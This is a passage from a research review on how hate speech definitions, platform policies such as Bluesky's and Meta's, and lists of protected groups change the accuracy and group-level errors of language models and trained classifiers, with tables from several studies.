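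Mistral mostly got worse as the definition grew, until the prompt mentioned implicit hate. Its best definition combined that clause with one on the consequences of hate speech. This definition raised macro-F1 to 81.7 on HateCheck, and from 56.1 without a definition to 62.2 on the Dynamically Generated dataset. On the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, none of the definitions improved on Mistral's score of 79.1 without one.

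Llama 3 also did best without a definition on two of the datasets, and adding one raised its score by about two points on the third. The researchers suspect that its training data included HateCheck, which would explain its high score there without a definition.

A longer definition isn't necessarily more specific. For example, the longer description of the form of communication lists written language, spoken language and actions as possible forms of hate speech, which doesn't help decide any case when all the posts are written. The clauses on exceptions and implicit hate do help decide particular cases, and they had clearer effects on the types of error.

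Wording alone could also matter as much as content. According to the researchers, the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus's own definition contains the same elements as their base definition, but Llama 3 scored 74.2 on that dataset with the corpus's definition and 70.7 with the base definition. This 3.5-point difference is larger than any gain Llama 3 got from the longer descriptions on the same dataset. The study did not measure how much scores change when a definition is paraphrased, so some of the effects it attributes to elements may come from their wording.

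### Clauses that make a model stricter or more lenient

The researchers also grouped the HateCheck cases by type. The next table gives Mistral's error rates for harmless cases that resemble hate speech, such as counter-speech and insults to individuals, and for two kinds of hateful case. All three definitions in the table include the list of characteristics. (The figures come from the paper's appendix, because a table in its main text repeats some of the results for misspelled hate in the row for indirect hate.)

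| Type of case | No definition | With implicit hate | With exceptions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading harmless cases | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Hate with altered spelling | 20.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Indirect or unusually phrased hate | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |

Compared with no definition (first column), the definition with an exceptions clause cut Mistral's errors on misleading harmless cases by a third, but Mistral missed more hate speech of both kinds. The improvement can't all be attributed to the clause, because the definition was added too. The second and last columns differ only in the exceptions clause, so comparing them isolates its effect better. Adding the clause cut errors on harmless cases by 2.3 percentage points but raised errors on hate speech by 4.5 points for altered spelling and 6.1 points for indirect hate.

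The clause exempts attacks on a person's personality traits, ideas or opinions. It doesn't cover "I h4te immigrants", which attacks a group and replaces a letter. Mistral seems to have become more lenient in general instead of applying the exception only to the cases it covers. In contrast, the clause on implicit hate made Mistral better at recognising hate with altered spelling, even though the clause mentions irony, stereotypes and misinformation instead.

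Llama 3 caught nearly all hate speech with or without a definition, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the misleading harmless cases without one and 67% when the definition mentioned implicit hate. Replacing the implicit-hate clause with an exceptions clause lowered this to 54%. On average across the definitions, Llama 3 flagged 94% of the cases in which someone quotes hate speech to oppose it. None of the constructed definitions mentions counter-speech, so even the longest gave no rule for these cases.

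### Many changed labels, little net improvement

A definition can change many labels while barely changing the overall score. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) counted these changes for structured decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and return the chosen answer and a score for every option. Such models appeal to platforms that need to apply different definitions cheaply. This need arises because the components of hate speech definitions vary between cultures and fields, as Korre, Muti and colleagues found in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

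The study compared prompts with and without a dataset's definition, using six configurations of these models and one model trained to apply supplied policies. Testing each on four datasets gave 28 comparisons. Adding the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in eight, lowered it in eight and had no clear effect in twelve. Across the six configurations, it changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of the labels.

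| Model and dataset | Labels changed | Corrected | Made wrong | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, HateXplain | 27.9% | 22.4% | 5.5% | +19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamically Generated | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Dynamically Generated | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| Jev, HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |

In the third row, nearly one label in five changed, but a developer who looked only at macro-F1 would conclude that the definition had little effect. Macro-F1 rose slightly, although more labels became wrong than became right, because it gives both classes equal weight.

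The prompts with a definition also described the possible labels, so these figures measure the combined effect of the definition and the label descriptions. The researchers paraphrased the datasets' criteria, except that they used Davidson's definition for HateXplain, whose annotation instructions are unpublished. They ran the study's two commercial language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, only with a definition, so the results don't show whether definitions help stronger models more reliably.

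In early experiments, Paschalides and colleagues supplied one generic definition for all four datasets. On HateXplain, it raised Qwen3.5-2B's macro-F1 by 23.6 points, compared with 19.7 points for Davidson's definition, which HateXplain is supposed to follow. This suggests that the model benefited mainly from having some definition of hate speech, and less from the particular requirements of Davidson's.

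They also tried splitting each definition into questions, such as whether a text targets people for a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive, and combining the answers with a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this significantly improved results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-2B, which had flagged almost every comment from the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. The questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives, and in 96% of these it labelled the text abusive but not an attack on identity, which is the distinction a definition should help it make. But another model, Laya, often classified hateful texts in the Dynamically Generated dataset as unintentional, and its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.28.

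Some of the gains may only reflect a change in how readily a model flags posts. To test this, the researchers kept the single question and used 200 labelled texts to choose the score above which a text counts as hateful. This adjustment did significantly better than the separate questions in three of nine comparisons and significantly worse in one. As with Mistral's exceptions clause, better results from a more detailed prompt don't prove that the model applied the details.

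### The notion a model already has

If models bring their own notion of an offence to the task, they should do better when that notion matches the rule. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine language models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic. They then used numerical representations of sentences to measure how similar each explanation was to the definitions used in six toxicity datasets.

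Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, models with a closer match labelled posts more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets, so the match accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Three measures of how well a model could reproduce a dataset's texts had no positive relation to accuracy, so memorised test posts are an unlikely explanation. But the correlation doesn't prove that a mismatched notion caused the errors, because more capable models might both explain toxicity better and label posts better.

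The researchers also looked at texts that a model had labelled wrongly when the prompt only named the task. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt optimisation corrected 34.8% of these errors. Errors the model had made with high confidence were especially likely to remain.

A definition that corrects a third of a model's errors can still make the model less accurate if it also turns enough correct labels into wrong ones. Suppose a model labels 80% of posts correctly without a definition. Correcting 34.8% of its errors would raise its accuracy by 7 percentage points, but turning 8.7% of its correct labels into wrong ones would cancel that gain. This may be why Paschalides and colleagues found as many losses as gains.

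Casanova and colleagues next gave the models the wrong definition on purpose. For a dataset about general toxicity, for instance, they used a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on someone's identity. The models' labels shifted, but their stated confidence didn't fall, so a platform can't rely on a model's confidence to detect a wrong rule in its prompt.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) created a more direct conflict by swapping the labels' definitions. HateXplain has three labels, "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", so there are six ways to assign the definitions, only one of them correct. The researchers compared the models' answers with the original labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

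| Model | Correct definitions | Average with mismatched definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The HateXplain scores of GPT-4 and Llama 3 don't fit well with Mohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. A model that ignored the definitions would have equal scores in both columns. A perfect classifier that always followed them would score 1 in the first column and about −0.2 in the second, assuming classes of equal size. Three of the five mismatches leave one label in place, which gives a score of 0, and the other two move all three labels, which gives −0.5. GPT-4 kept almost two thirds of its score, so the familiar names of the labels probably influenced it more than the definitions did. Phi-3 lost most of its score and seems to have followed the definitions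 more often. Mistral scored too close to chance to show whether it followed them.

No platform would define "normal" as an attack on a group, so this test exaggerates the conflict a real policy would create. The models are also old, and the results for protest suggest that 2026 models follow definitions much more closely. Definitions may also help more when a category's name gives a model little information. Mamaev and colleagues cite work on political events by He and colleagues (2026), in which macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633 with a richer codebook.

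### A complete platform policy

A real moderation policy is far more detailed than any of these definitions. Majumdar and colleagues tested their three-layer version of Bluesky's policy on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts with text and images. The set has 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation system had labelled, 1,000 similar posts that it hadn't, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's official label descriptions, and a third settled disagreements.

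The researchers gave 12 models the label descriptions alone, then added the community guidelines, the enforcement details or both. On the random posts, adding the enforcement details improved every model's F1 score, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the flagging rates. Adding only the guidelines had a less consistent effect. With all three, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each reached 0.52, and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system.

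One would expect the details to reduce the number of flags, because they add exceptions. The short description of the "rude" label prohibits crude language without a constructive purpose, but the details allow crude language that expresses excitement or exasperation and doesn't attack anyone. A similar note exempts dark humour from the ban on threats.

The improvement in F1 came from a small number of posts. On the random posts, 95% of Gemma's decisions and 96% of Qwen's were the same at every level of detail. F1 could still rise because only 2.7% of these posts, about 27, broke the policy. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of flagged posts and rule-breaking posts. If a model flags 60 posts, 18 of them correctly, its F1 is 36/87, or 0.41. If it stops flagging 17 of the false positives, its F1 rises to 36/70, or 0.51, although only 1.7% of its decisions have changed. With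 so few rule-breaking posts, each one also accounts for almost 4 percentage points of recall, so small differences between models mean little.

To see which rules the models used, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to quote the policy to justify their decisions on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemma never cited 50% of the 177 rules, and Qwen never cited 47%. This doesn't show that the models ignored half the policy, because the guidelines cover matters such as copyright, spam and evading bans, which have no label of their own in the benchmark. A model may also give a reason after the fact that didn't influence its decision.

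The citations are more useful where models disagree. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Gemma classed a post that crudely insulted Christ as intolerance of Christians, while Qwen classed it as only rude. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27). Even a 3,000-word policy can evidently leave it unclear which clause applies to a post.

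### Examples in place of details

Platforms could instead show a model earlier decisions and let it infer the details. Majumdar and colleagues tested this by combining the short label descriptions with ten examples for each label and ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. With them, Gemini's F1 on the random posts was 0.59, almost the same as with the complete policy. Gemma's fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because its precision dropped from 0.42 to 0.31, even though its recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92. The examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and Gemini 2.7 times more expensive.

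Examples that resembled the post under review gave the worst results. Across ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples, 17.2% with random ones and 13.6% with typical ones. In many of the additional errors, the models labelled harmless posts as rude. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models matched superficial words and images.

The choice of safe examples may have contributed. They all came from verified organisations such as news media and government bodies, so they couldn't show how an ordinary user's harmless joke differs from a rude post. A model given these examples could label informal posts as rude and official ones as safe. That would be the same kind of shortcut Si and colleagues created with a prompt whose toxic examples all mentioned the same religion.

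A model trained on one set of rules can flag posts very differently when given another policy in its prompt, but still perform worse than a general model. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect unsafe prompts and AI responses using a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, reached 0.44 with the same policy. On the posts from verified organisations, all of which were safe, Llama Guard flagged 15.3% with its own list and 4.5% with Bluesky's policy.

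### Why the results differ

More detailed definitions improved every model on random Bluesky posts but often made models worse on hate speech datasets, partly because the tests contain different shares of prohibited posts. Suppose an exceptions clause makes a model more lenient, lowering its recall from 80% to 70% and its false positive rate from 5% to 2.5%. The table shows the resulting F1 in two samples of 1,000 posts, one with roughly the share of prohibited posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample and the other with roughly the share in the *Modular Taxonomy*'s test sets.

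| | 27 prohibited posts | 680 prohibited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clause | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| After the clause | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The same change in behaviour clearly improves results on the first sample and clearly worsens them on the second. Majumdar and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The details helped less on posts similar to those Bluesky had labelled, 35% of which broke the policy, and hardly at all on the labelled posts themselves, 84% of which did. Since most posts on a real service are harmless, the random sample is the better guide to how such a clause would work in practice, at least for a model that flags too much.

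Whether adding a clause to the prompt helps depends on the errors a model makes without it. Mistral missed a lot of hate speech, so it benefited from a clause that made it stricter. Llama 3 already flagged too much, and the same clause increased its errors on harmless posts. A prompt developed for one model may therefore not suit another.

The studies also differ in how well their labels match the definition in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts under the official descriptions and agreed on additional rules for cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. The enforcement details in the prompt cover some of the same cases, so a model that followed them would tend to agree with the annotators. The same can't be assumed for the older hate speech datasets, because Khurana and colleagues found that their labels often depart from their definitions.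 For instance, a model that followed the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus's definition would be marked wrong for flagging the posts that call men trash but are labelled non-hateful.

Better test data could separate these possibilities. Paschalides and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion. If a model then missed an attack on men, researchers could check whether it had failed to detect the insult, failed to count men as a possible target, or correctly applied a definition that excludes them.

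## What does a list of protected groups do?

Definitions of hate speech identify its possible targets in three ways. Some give a closed list of characteristics, some give an open list that ends in words such as "or other characteristics", and some list no groups and describe the attack instead. The base definition in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* is of the third kind, since it refers to a group's "inherent characteristics" without naming any.

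"Artists are parasites to our society" isn't hate speech under HateCheck's closed list, because the list doesn't include profession. A moderator using an open list has to decide whether profession resembles the listed characteristics, and one using the base definition has to decide whether being an artist is inherent. Only the closed list makes the rule more specific here. An open list mostly names groups that people would have included anyway.

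A reader may also mistake a list meant to be complete for a set of examples. Paschalides and colleagues avoided this in their prompt for HateCheck with the sentence "Abuse without a protected-group target is not hate under this definition."

### Reasons for and against a list

Facebook's early history shows why a platform might want a list. In 2008, its moderators worked from a single page of rules, which required them to remove a few kinds of image and "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable", according to the ProPublica investigation *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017). Dave Willner, who reviewed about 15,000 photos a day, found this too loose, and by the time he left in 2013 he had overseen a rulebook of 15,000 words. Moderators who share a list can at least agree on which groups to protect, even if their sympathies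 differ. Facebook wanted this consistency because it applied one set of rules worldwide.

A list can also match the groups that the law protects. Khurana and colleagues note that EU law requires member states to cover some groups, while only some member states protect others. A classifier that helps the police should flag only punishable content, so it needs the list from the relevant statute.

The *Modular Taxonomy* objects to defining hate speech by protected groups mainly because the definition is circular. It relies on a second concept, "protected group", which itself needs a definition and varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities. The paper therefore recommends describing how the attack relates to characteristics attributed to the group. It accepts a list of protected groups as an addition, but not as the defining factor.

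However, "inherent characteristics" is also open to dispute. People can change their religion, yet nearly every hate speech policy protects it. A closed list makes its choices explicit, even though it doesn't justify them. The objection is therefore stronger against a rule that only mentions "protected groups" than against one that lists them.

A list can also be a replaceable part of a system. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores the explanations that models give for their labels, partly by whether an explanation names a group on a chosen list. The default is a United Nations list, but users can choose Meta's, Twitter's or YouTube's, or supply their own. One weakness is that an explanation for a "non-hateful" label gets no points for consistency if it names a listed group, even if it correctly explains that the post praises gay people.

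### From Facebook's subset rule to Meta's current list

One of the training slides that ProPublica obtained asked moderators which of three groups Facebook protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Facebook's list covered race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. If $P$ is this list and $C$ is the set of characteristics that describe a group, Facebook protected the group only if

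$$C \subseteq P$$

White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list, but Black children were not, because age wasn't. Adding a word to an attack could therefore make it permissible. Moderators left up a post in which a US congressman called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, because the adjective made the target a subset of a religious group. But they deleted a post by the activist Didi Delgado that began "All white people are racist".

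According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook didn't protect subsets of protected groups because some of them, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and its default was to allow speech. The rule was specific enough to give a clear answer for every combination of characteristics, which could help moderators decide consistently, but the answers were hard to defend as fair.

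Meta's current policy has a more flexible list. It treats age as protected when it appears together with a protected characteristic, and it gives characteristics such as occupation "some protections" under the same condition. The table compares the two versions on a plain reading. It leaves out threats and calls for violence, which Meta now covers mainly in a separate policy.

| Group described | Facebook in 2017 | Meta in late 2026 |
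|---|---|---|
| White men | Protected | Protected |
| Black children | Not protected | Protected |
| Female drivers | Not protected | Partly, if driving counts as an occupation |
| Radicalised Muslims | Not protected | Not against the worst attacks, if the phrase means less than half of Muslims |
| Migrants | Only against dehumanising generalisations | Only against the worst attacks |

The fourth row reflects an exception for groups "representing less than half of a group". Moderators no longer check every characteristic against the list, but they may have to estimate how many people a phrase covers. Migrants have had an intermediate status since the arrival of Syrian refugees in Europe. In 2017, this status led to an instruction that users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth".

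Changing which acts count as attacks can weaken a group's protection even if the list of protected groups stays the same. Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, but The Intercept (2025) noted that the policy still prohibited direct attacks based on race, ethnicity, national origin and other characteristics. Meta's change log shows that an older version gave "I hate" and "I can't stand" as examples of prohibited expressions. The current list of attacks contains neither, but the policy's introduction still mentions "expressions of contempt or disgust", so it is unclear whether a post saying "I can't stand women" violates the policy.

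### Should dominant groups count?

A list of characteristics such as race and sex protects white people and men unless the rule excludes them. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that Facebook's colour-blind approach would "protect the people who least need it". Khurana and colleagues argue that hateful statements about non-dominant groups can do far more damage than those about dominant groups, because groups in power can control how they are portrayed. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) add an argument from theorists of language that an insult to a marginalised group recalls a history of violence and oppression, which an insult to a dominant group usually doesn't.

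One argument for the opposing position is consistency. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said that the company's policies wouldn't always lead to perfect outcomes because they applied to people with very different ideas about what is acceptable to share. The law also doesn't always distinguish between dominant and other groups. Khurana and colleagues found that Dutch law, for example, sometimes protects both.

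It can also be hard to tell who is dominant. Yoder and colleagues looked for the words most typical of hate against white people, men and Christians. The words typical of hate against white people included "redneck", which targets poor people, and a slur for white women who have relationships with Black men. "Catholic" was typical of hate against Christians, although white supremacist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan have also attacked Catholics. A rule that excludes dominant groups could therefore leave some marginalised members of those groups unprotected.

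People tend to see attacks on dominant groups as less severe. In a slide deck, Facebook (2019) reported research in which people considered "boys are gross" less severe than the same statement about the trans community, although both violated the rules. Yoder and colleagues cite a similar difference in the severity ratings of the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. That difference may be one reason classifiers trained on the corpus missed attacks on men.

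Yoder and colleagues also tested whether training on hate against dominant groups worsens classifiers' performance. They removed this hate from seven datasets, replaced it with other posts and retrained a small language model. Performance improved significantly on two datasets. As a control, they removed hate against non-dominant groups that were about equally common in the data. This also improved performance on two datasets but lowered it on a third. Developers therefore have little technical reason to exclude dominant groups, so the decision has to rest on the moral and legal arguments.

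### Adding a list to a definition

The *Modular Taxonomy* tests what a list adds to a prompt. For each model and test set, the researchers took the best of their eight definitions without a list and added an open list of ten characteristics, including race, gender, religion and social status. The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100.

| Test set | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
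|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.44 | −1.33 | −0.60 |
| Dynamically Generated | +0.82 | +0.23 | −1.15 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | −0.87 | +0.77 | −0.58 |

The list raised the score in three cases and lowered it in six, with an average change of −0.35 points. These changes are too small to show that lists do harm. The researchers had chosen each starting definition because it scored highest, so luck had probably raised some of those scores, and a slight fall would be expected after any neutral change.

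The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the list is open and excludes nobody. A model couldn't learn from it that attacks on artists don't count. It also couldn't learn that the Dynamically Generated dataset excludes men and white people, since the list includes race and gender without any such limit. The models were also small and had presumably already learned that racism and homophobia are hate speech. A closed list might have had a larger effect, but the study didn't include one.

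### The same sentence about seven groups

An overall score can also hide unequal treatment of the groups on a list. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested for this in four language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It used the 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful, 96 not) that exist in the same form for all seven HateCheck groups, which gave 2,947 sentences. The models received no definition at first and had to give a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

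All four did well overall, with a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole of HateCheck. To compare groups, Wang and Song calculated the excess error of each group $g$:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(e_{t,g} - \bar{e}_{t,-g}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of templates. The error $e_{t,g}$ is 1 if the model mislabels template $t$ when it mentions group $g$, and 0 otherwise. $\bar{e}_{t,-g}$ is the average error for the six other groups on the same template. Only the group changes within a template, so the difference can't come from one group appearing in harder sentences.

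Suppose a model labels sentences built from ten hateful templates. It misses the sentence about women in three templates, and in one of those three it also misses the sentence about immigrants. It makes no other mistakes. The table shows the contribution of each template.

| Templates | Women | Immigrants | Each other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with only women missed | 1 each | −1/6 each | −1/6 each |
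| One with women and immigrants missed | 5/6 | 5/6 | −2/6 |
| Seven with no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess error (sum divided by ten) | 28.3 points | 5.0 points | −6.7 points |

The seven excess errors always add up to zero, so the measure is relative. A model that missed every hateful sentence would have an excess error of zero for every group. Excess error is therefore useful only alongside a measure of overall accuracy.

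On the hateful templates, Hy4's excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points, or about 27 more missed sentences than for the average other group. DeepSeek's was 4.4 points and GLM's was 1.6 points. MiniMax's, at 0.6 points, was not clearly different from zero. Hy4 also had an excess error of 2.9 points for immigrants. Changing only the group changed Hy4's label in 10.5% of the hateful templates and MiniMax's in 0.9%, so not all current models have this problem.

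### Why a list didn't close the gap

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. The definition contains a closed list of protected characteristics, which includes sex and gender identity.

| Excess misses | No definition | With definition | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to 0.5) |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.5) |
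| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (1.8 to 6.1) |

The gaps for women remained. Hy4's and DeepSeek's shrank, but neither reduction was statistically significant, and GLM's hardly changed. Wang and Song's conclusion that the definition left the gaps intact is somewhat too strong, because the intervals are wide enough that it could have removed nearly half of Hy4's gap and almost all of DeepSeek's.

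The models' stated reasons suggest why naming sex didn't help more. Without a definition, Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful and called it "personal dislike toward a specific individual". It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful, giving their gender identity as the reason. Hy4 showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song compared, and DeepSeek in 9 of 16. With the definition in the prompt, the models still treated the statement as personal dislike in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses and 8 of DeepSeek's 9.

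The models apparently recognized women as a protected group but failed to classify the abuse as directed at women as a group. What ties abuse to a group is a separate question from which groups are on the list, and Khurana and colleagues raise it with the example "They should lock you up!" A rule could address it more directly by stating that abuse counts when it names the group, even if it addresses one person.

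The reasons are weaker evidence than these counts imply. Wang and Song classified them by searching for phrases such as "personal dislike" and "an individual". A model that labels a sentence non-hateful has to give some reason, and denying that the sentence attacks a group is an obvious one. Part of the contrast with the reasons for hateful labels therefore comes from having to justify the label. Models can also give reasons that had no influence on their labels.

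One could also object that the same template can mean different things when the group changes. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. DeepSeek and GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful, which is defensible if the definition requires abuse to be about group membership, though HateCheck's annotators disagreed with this reading. The objection also doesn't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about the whole group.

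A closed list can remove protection from groups it doesn't name, as the result for immigrants shows. HateCheck's definition names national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Given this definition, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had previously flagged, on the grounds that immigrants weren't listed. Wang and Song see an asymmetry in which models follow a list when it leaves a group out but resist it when it includes one. A simpler explanation is that Hy4 read the definition literally. HateCheck labels attacks on immigrants hateful even though its definition doesn't name them, so these "errors" reflect a gap in the definition. Annotators in the study by Ross and colleagues faced the same problem, because Twitter's list included national origin but not refugee status.

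Most of the apparent difference in false positives between groups came instead from the selection of test sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On templates that were identical across groups, the excess error for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still matters, because it silences members of the group.

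All four models also misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, though only about 3 shared errors would be expected if the models erred independently. In 24 of these cases, they flagged abuse of an individual or an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage." The models seem to classify more kinds of abuse as hate speech than HateCheck's list of protected groups allows. Wang and Song didn't repeat these cases with the definition, so it isn't clear whether a closed list would have corrected the errors.

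The study used short, artificial English sentences, one definition, and four models from Chinese companies. The results may differ for real posts, other models, or a definition with clearer wording. An obvious next test would be a prompt that names women and immigrants as groups instead of listing sex and national origin.

### Groups missing from the training data

Listing a group helps a classifier trained on labels only if the training data contain posts about that group. Yoder and colleagues tested what happens when those posts are missing. They used four datasets to build a separate collection for hate against each of ten groups, including women, Black people, Jews and men. Each collection was 30% hateful and drew equally on the four sources, to limit differences between datasets. They trained a separate copy of the same small language model on each collection and tested every copy on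 all the collections.

F1 for hateful posts was often above 70 out of 100 when classifiers were trained and tested on the same group, but often fell below 40 when the groups differed. Classifiers transferred better between groups of the same kind, such as two ethnic groups, than from ethnic or religious groups to groups defined by gender or sexuality. Transfer between marginalised and dominant groups caused smaller losses. Adding "or other characteristics" to annotation guidelines is therefore unlikely to make a classifier recognise hate against a group absent from its training data.

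Part of the failure may come from classifiers learning the names and slurs for each group, which made up most of the words typical of hate against it, instead of what an attack looks like. But hate also draws on stereotypes and events specific to a group, through words such as "oven" in antisemitic posts and "bathroom" in attacks on LGBTQ+ people. Even a classifier that ignored group names would have to learn these references. The collections also differed in size, from about 1,800 training posts to 28,000, although Yoder and colleagues doubt that this explains much.

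*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark that could help separate these causes. Some of its tests combine familiar targets with new threats, comparisons or opinions, while others use new targets as well. If a classifier handles a new attack on a familiar target but fails when the target is also new, the unfamiliar target is probably the main problem.

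Researchers have also tried to train classifiers that can handle new groups. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Risius and colleagues, 2024) introduces GetFair, which filters information about the target group out of a post's numerical representation. A second network predicts the group from the filtered version, and training adjusts the filter until the predictions fail. GetFair generates each filter from word vectors for the group's name, so it can produce one for a group that wasn't in the training data.

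In one test, Chen and colleagues held out all posts about Muslims and white people from training. GetFair classified 73.7% of those posts correctly, compared with 50.7% to 68.9% for five other methods of reducing bias. With GetFair, the groups' false positive rates differed from the overall rate by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and their false negative rates by 0.9 points. One of the other methods had almost the same gap in false positives but an F1 of only 0.42, compared with 0.73 for GetFair, so a classifier can have similar false positive rates across groups and still detect hate speech poorly.

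The comparison doesn't include an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer problem GetFair solves. It also assumes that a rule should treat all groups alike. If a rule excludes white people from protection, as the Dynamically Generated dataset's guidelines do, the classifier needs the information that GetFair removes.

### Lists of identity terms

Developers also use lists of identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman", to correct bias in trained classifiers. These lists are part of the training method, not of the rule. Dixon and colleagues, for example, had to know which terms were over-represented in toxic comments before they could add harmless passages containing them.

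Some hate speech detectors still flag harmless texts about gay people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a replication study, tested several detectors on texts written by language models. Of the 595 texts that Perspective API flagged in the category for gay people, only 87 were hateful, a precision of about 15%. One of the false positives began "Gay people are awesome". All but one of the detectors did badly on this category. The original study's data had not shown this problem, so it may depend on how the newer models write.

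Kennedy and colleagues (2020) also use a list. Their method measures how much each listed term contributes to a classifier's output and penalises large contributions during training. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) object that such methods can't correct a bias against groups missing from the list. They propose a method that needs no list.

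It is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model such as BERT combines information from the words in a sentence. To represent word $i$, the model gives each word $j$ a weight $a_{ij}$. The entropy of these weights is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Entropy is low if the model concentrates on one or two words and high if it spreads its attention over the sentence. When a classifier wrongly flagged a friendly sentence containing "girl", it had represented that word almost entirely by itself. Attanasio and colleagues therefore reward high entropy during training. They subtract a multiple of the average entropy $H^\ell$ in each layer $\ell$ from the usual classification loss $L_C$:

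$$L = L_C - \alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward. The reward applies to every word, so nobody has to decide in advance which words are likely to cause bias.

The researchers trained BERT to detect misogyny in English tweets. They tested it on real tweets and on artificial sentences that used synonyms for "woman" equally often in hateful and harmless contexts. For the artificial sentences, the table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

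| Training method | AUC, artificial sentences | F1 for misogyny, real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0% | 70.2 |
| List of 24 identity terms | 78.1% | 60.5 |
| Same list without "women" and "woman" | 68.6% | 43.7 |
| Attention method, no list | 80.1% | 70.8 |

The complete list reduced bias but made the classifier worse at finding misogyny in real tweets. Without "women" and "woman", the list-based method did worse than ordinary BERT on both measures. This is a severe test, since few people would omit those words from a list meant for misogyny, but it is a more realistic model of a service whose list omits a group that its users discuss. The list-based method's results varied much more between training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

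The attention method isn't a general solution. On Italian tweets, every method, including this one, had an AUC below 50% on the artificial sentences; the attention method's was 48.6%. It also discourages the classifier from relying on any single word, even when the rule makes that word important. Meta's policy, for instance, prohibits describing people with slurs, so a single word can be nearly enough to decide a case. Neither method gives the classifier any information about which groups the rule protects.

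## Can a classifier be trained to follow whatever rule it is given?

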